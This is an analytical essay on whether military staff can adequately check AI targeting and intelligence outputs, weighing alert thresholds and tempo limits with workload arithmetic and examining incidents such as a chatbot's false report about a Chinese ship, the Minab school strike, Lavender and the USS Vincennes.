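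The technician may also stop questioning alerts the software has already sorted, a risk that Conklin and colleagues recognise. Adjusting checks to workload is still probably better than letting an exhausted person ignore the whole display, because it at least prioritises the most serious alerts and records the rest. A fair trial would plant intrusions during the busiest periods and compare the two approaches.

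### Sending fewer outputs, or slower ones

A headquarters can reduce how much operators have to check by raising the confidence a system needs before it reports something. Suppose a detector reports 40 possible vehicles an hour, of which 20 are real, and the operator has time to check 21. If the operator picks at random, about ten or eleven of those will be real. With a higher threshold, the detector might report 21, of which 15 are real. The operator can then check them all and confirm 15 real vehicles, but the detector no longer reports the other five.

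The drawback is therefore that some vehicles are missed. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a supply convoy in a quiet sector, but it is much less attractive for missile launchers, where one missed vehicle could matter more than a hundred false alarms.

Limits on tempo give each decision a minimum amount of time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* implies such a limit in its definition of meaningful deliberation, since an operator cannot have sufficient time if decisions arrive too fast. The bill in Congress that would require a second, non-AI source for each target would also slow the process in practice, because no strike could proceed until someone found that source.

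Army leaders have a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If each check takes 2 minutes, twenty people working at 70% utilisation could make 420 decisions an hour, and reaching 1,000 would take 48 people. A limit on utilisation can therefore mean fewer decisions an hour or more staff, and a commander could choose which.

Some limits would be easy to meet most of the time. If targets had arrived steadily at their average pace, about eleven people could have given every target in the war with Iran a half-hour check. The limits would be harder to meet in busy hours, when a launcher might fire while its nomination as a target waited to be checked.

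Extra time does not guarantee a better check. The Australian medical students had no deadline, and many still missed a dangerous medicine after opening the page that described it. If software locked the "approve" button for 60 seconds, a tired officer could spend the minute looking at something else. A forced wait would probably work better with a prompt to recheck the evidence.

Slowing down is also possible only when one's own side sets the pace. A headquarters that is choosing targets can delay a strike until someone has checked the intercept. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot control when the missiles arrive, so the remaining options are simpler checks, more people or letting the software act unchecked.

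## What wartime incidents show about checking

Wartime incidents involve trained staff and real consequences, which most of the experiments lacked. But they have no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same people would have done without the software or with orders to check more carefully. Researchers therefore can't use an incident to measure the effect of an AI aid or the effort of checking its output. The public also hears mainly about errors that caused or nearly caused a disaster, and rarely about those that an analyst caught early.

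Published accounts of the incidents give no workload measurements. They are more useful for working out where an error began, what evidence would have exposed it, and whether anyone had time to look for that evidence.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report "immediately set off alarm bells", according to Lillis and Cohen, who first reported the incident for CNN.

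According to Schuler's summary of CNN's account, the mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report.

The analyst was the first person who could have checked the claim, by comparing it with the manifest and the intercepts. Smugglers falsify manifests, so a manifest can't prove what is in a crate, but the analyst only had to find out whether the sources supported the claim about nuclear components. How hard that was depends on how the chatbot made the error, which The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls a hallucination. If the chatbot invented the components,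 a search of the sources would have found no mention of them, but if it drew a bad inference from an ambiguous intercept, the analyst would have needed to reason through the evidence to reject it.

The officers who received the report could also have checked it, but they had less reason to. It looked like any other intelligence report, and readers normally assume that the analyst has already examined the evidence. CNN's reporting, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), indicates that officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they "dug deeper" just before the planned operation. By then armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air.

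Nobody has published how long all this took. It was long enough to plan an interception and launch aircraft, so there was probably time for a half-hour check. The check would also have been well worth doing. Even if only one such report in 1,000 were false, and an hour's check caught 80% of the false ones, checking would save time overall as long as each false report wasted more than 1,250 hours of work. Putting 300 people on alert for five hours uses 1,500 hours, even without counting the risk of a clash with China.

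Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's story doesn't explain exactly how officials discovered the error. If the military reviews the evidence before every boarding, its last safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before but didn't indicate how often.

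The incident looks to Keating like a textbook case of automation bias. That is the most natural reading, but an analyst with a dozen urgent requests might have forwarded the report for lack of time, and no account describes this analyst's workload. People also failed to question sources before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers", but that AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

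The whole account depends on four anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

### The school in Minab

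On the first day of the war, in late February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, Keating writes. The school was one of about 1,000 targets US forces hit that day.

The best-supported explanation is that the military relied on old data. According to CNN's sources, who had heard preliminary findings and are cited by Air Force Times, Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a later Los Angeles Times report that investigators identified two central failures: staff missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and military computer systems did not share information with each other.

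The role of AI is much less certain. Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report that Air Force Times cites. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven finds potential targets by cross-referencing public information with classified data, and suggests that the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases are among its sources. Maven could therefore have taken the school's location from the outdated record, but staff could also have copied that record onto a target list by hand. None of these accounts establishes that Maven used the record or that a model misclassified the building.

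Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target, and Air Force Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. It is also unclear how much time anyone had to check. US forces struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, and checking each for half an hour would keep 21 people busy around the clock. This calculation probably overstates the pressure, because staff can check fixed sites, such as a school, long before a war begins. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), by the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, asks whether the pace of operations leaves enough time for meaningful verification. They also write that Central Command claimed to generate 1,000 targets an hour. That is 24 times the first-day strike rate, so if the figure is right, staff had far more nominations to sort than the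 number of strikes suggests.

More time would have helped only if staff had used it to look at different evidence. An officer who compared the proposed target with the Defense Intelligence Agency's record would have found a match, because the coordinates came from that record, and could have approved the strike after a careful but useless check. A recent satellite image might have shown a playground or children arriving in the morning, and the analyst's note would have resolved the question in seconds.

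The note shows that somebody had already identified the building. The failure was in getting that knowledge to the people planning the strike. The note may never have reached them because the computer systems did not share information, or it may have reached someone who overlooked it among hundreds of others. In the second case, overload would be part of the cause.

This lends some support to the case for Maven, because a shared map that displayed the note beside the target might have prevented the strike and saved staff a search.

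### The changes to Maven

Palantir has since upgraded Maven so that it re-reviews the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report that Keating summarises. The upgrade doesn't prove that Maven nominated the school, because a company may improve its product after an accident whether or not the product caused it.

An automatic review takes none of operators' time when it finds nothing wrong. It could catch a case like Minab if it compared the old record with newer images or analysts' notes. If Maven had no access to the note, however, repeated checks of the outdated record could all give the same result.

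The upgrade could also create work. If it had flagged one in ten of the first day's targets as doubtful, half-hour checks on those 100 targets would have taken 50 hours. A warning that gave only the age of a record might not help much, since adding the age of information to RoboLeader's explanations undid most of their benefit.

Nor would the upgrade satisfy the bill in Congress that would require a second, non-AI source for each target.

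### Lavender and the dispute over rubber stamps

Lavender, Israel's database of risk scores, is the best-known alleged case of people approving AI outputs without checking them. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Some reports described reviews lasting under a minute.

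If those reports are accurate, the reviewers can't have done much checking. To check a score based on phone calls and changes of address, an officer would have to find out who was using the phone, whether the contacts were fighters or relatives, and whether the person had moved to avoid detection or because their home had been bombed. They would need to consult several independent sources, which even an alert and rested officer couldn't do in seconds.

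In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite a single 2024 source, and they word the footnote cautiously because the controversy is outside the scope of their paper. The footnote weakens the claim about timing but does not settle how carefully officers reviewed each name.

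The disagreement affects what would reduce the errors. Suppose Lavender nominates 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and a half-hour check catches 80% of mistakes. Checking everyone would take 50 hours and remove eight of the ten. If officers approve all 100 because they don't have 50 hours, more staff or fewer nominations would help. If commanders accept that about ten names are wrong, an officer with plenty of time may still approve a doubtful nomination because it meets the official standard. Commanders would then have to raise the standard.

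Both accounts could be partly true, since commanders who accept a high error rate may also want quick approvals. The reports mention pressure and fatigue, but nobody has published how many nominations each officer handled or how long they worked.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar tracking to weapons control, had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and substituted their own incorrect judgment. The Aegis operators were in a similar position to people using AI decision-support systems today, although Aegis was not AI in the current sense.

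The crew fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, while their ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but Aegis data available on their own consoles showed it climbing. They could have corrected their mistake by checking their belief against the system's output.

Kahn and colleagues use the shootdown to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. But aversion implies distrust of the machine, and some of the crew may have misread or misremembered what it showed, much as students in the prescribing experiment missed dangers described on pages they had opened. Training a crew to trust the software would do little to correct such errors, because people who make them think its output matches their own judgment.

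People have also been right to reject a machine's output. Keating recalls that in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised early-warning system appeared to detect an American missile launch. He believed the warning was false, and he was right. A rule to always follow the computer might have saved the airliner, but it would have led Petrov to report a false warning as a real attack.

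### Whether targeting now outpaces authentication

The congressional hearing on human control of AI targeting took place on 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published the story about the Chinese ship. Oliverio reports that witnesses warned AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets. An officer can approve a target with a click, but authenticating it means confirming that it is what the software indicates.

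This testimony is informed opinion, not a measurement of how long authentication takes. The incidents give it mixed support:

| Incident | Origin of the error | Time to check | What is known about workload | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | A chatbot's claim about cargo | Probably enough | Nothing | Unchecked acceptance |
| Minab school | An outdated database record | Unknown, but the building was a fixed target | About 1,000 targets struck in a day, with staffing unknown | Bad input |
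| Lavender | Wrong risk scores | Seconds in early reports, which Kahn and colleagues dispute | Reports of pressure and fatigue | Unchecked acceptance, perhaps as a matter of policy |
| USS Vincennes | The crew's misjudgment of an aircraft | Minutes | Extreme stress during a gun battle | Overload |

The Vincennes is the clearest case of overload, but the load came from the battle and from an aircraft the crew thought was attacking, not from checking the machine's output. The case supports the general claim that people under heavy load misjudge the evidence in front of them, but it gives no reason to think that AI outputs create the load. Lavender would match the witnesses' warning more closely if officers really had only seconds for each name.

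The ship report is more consistent with unchecked acceptance than with overload, because the military had time to prepare a boarding and officials found the mistake when they finally examined the evidence. An analyst's heavy workload could still have contributed.

Minab fits neither explanation well on the current evidence. Requiring analysts to trace every AI claim to its source would probably have stopped the report about the Chinese ship, but at Minab it would have led them to the Defense Intelligence Agency's record, which was wrong.
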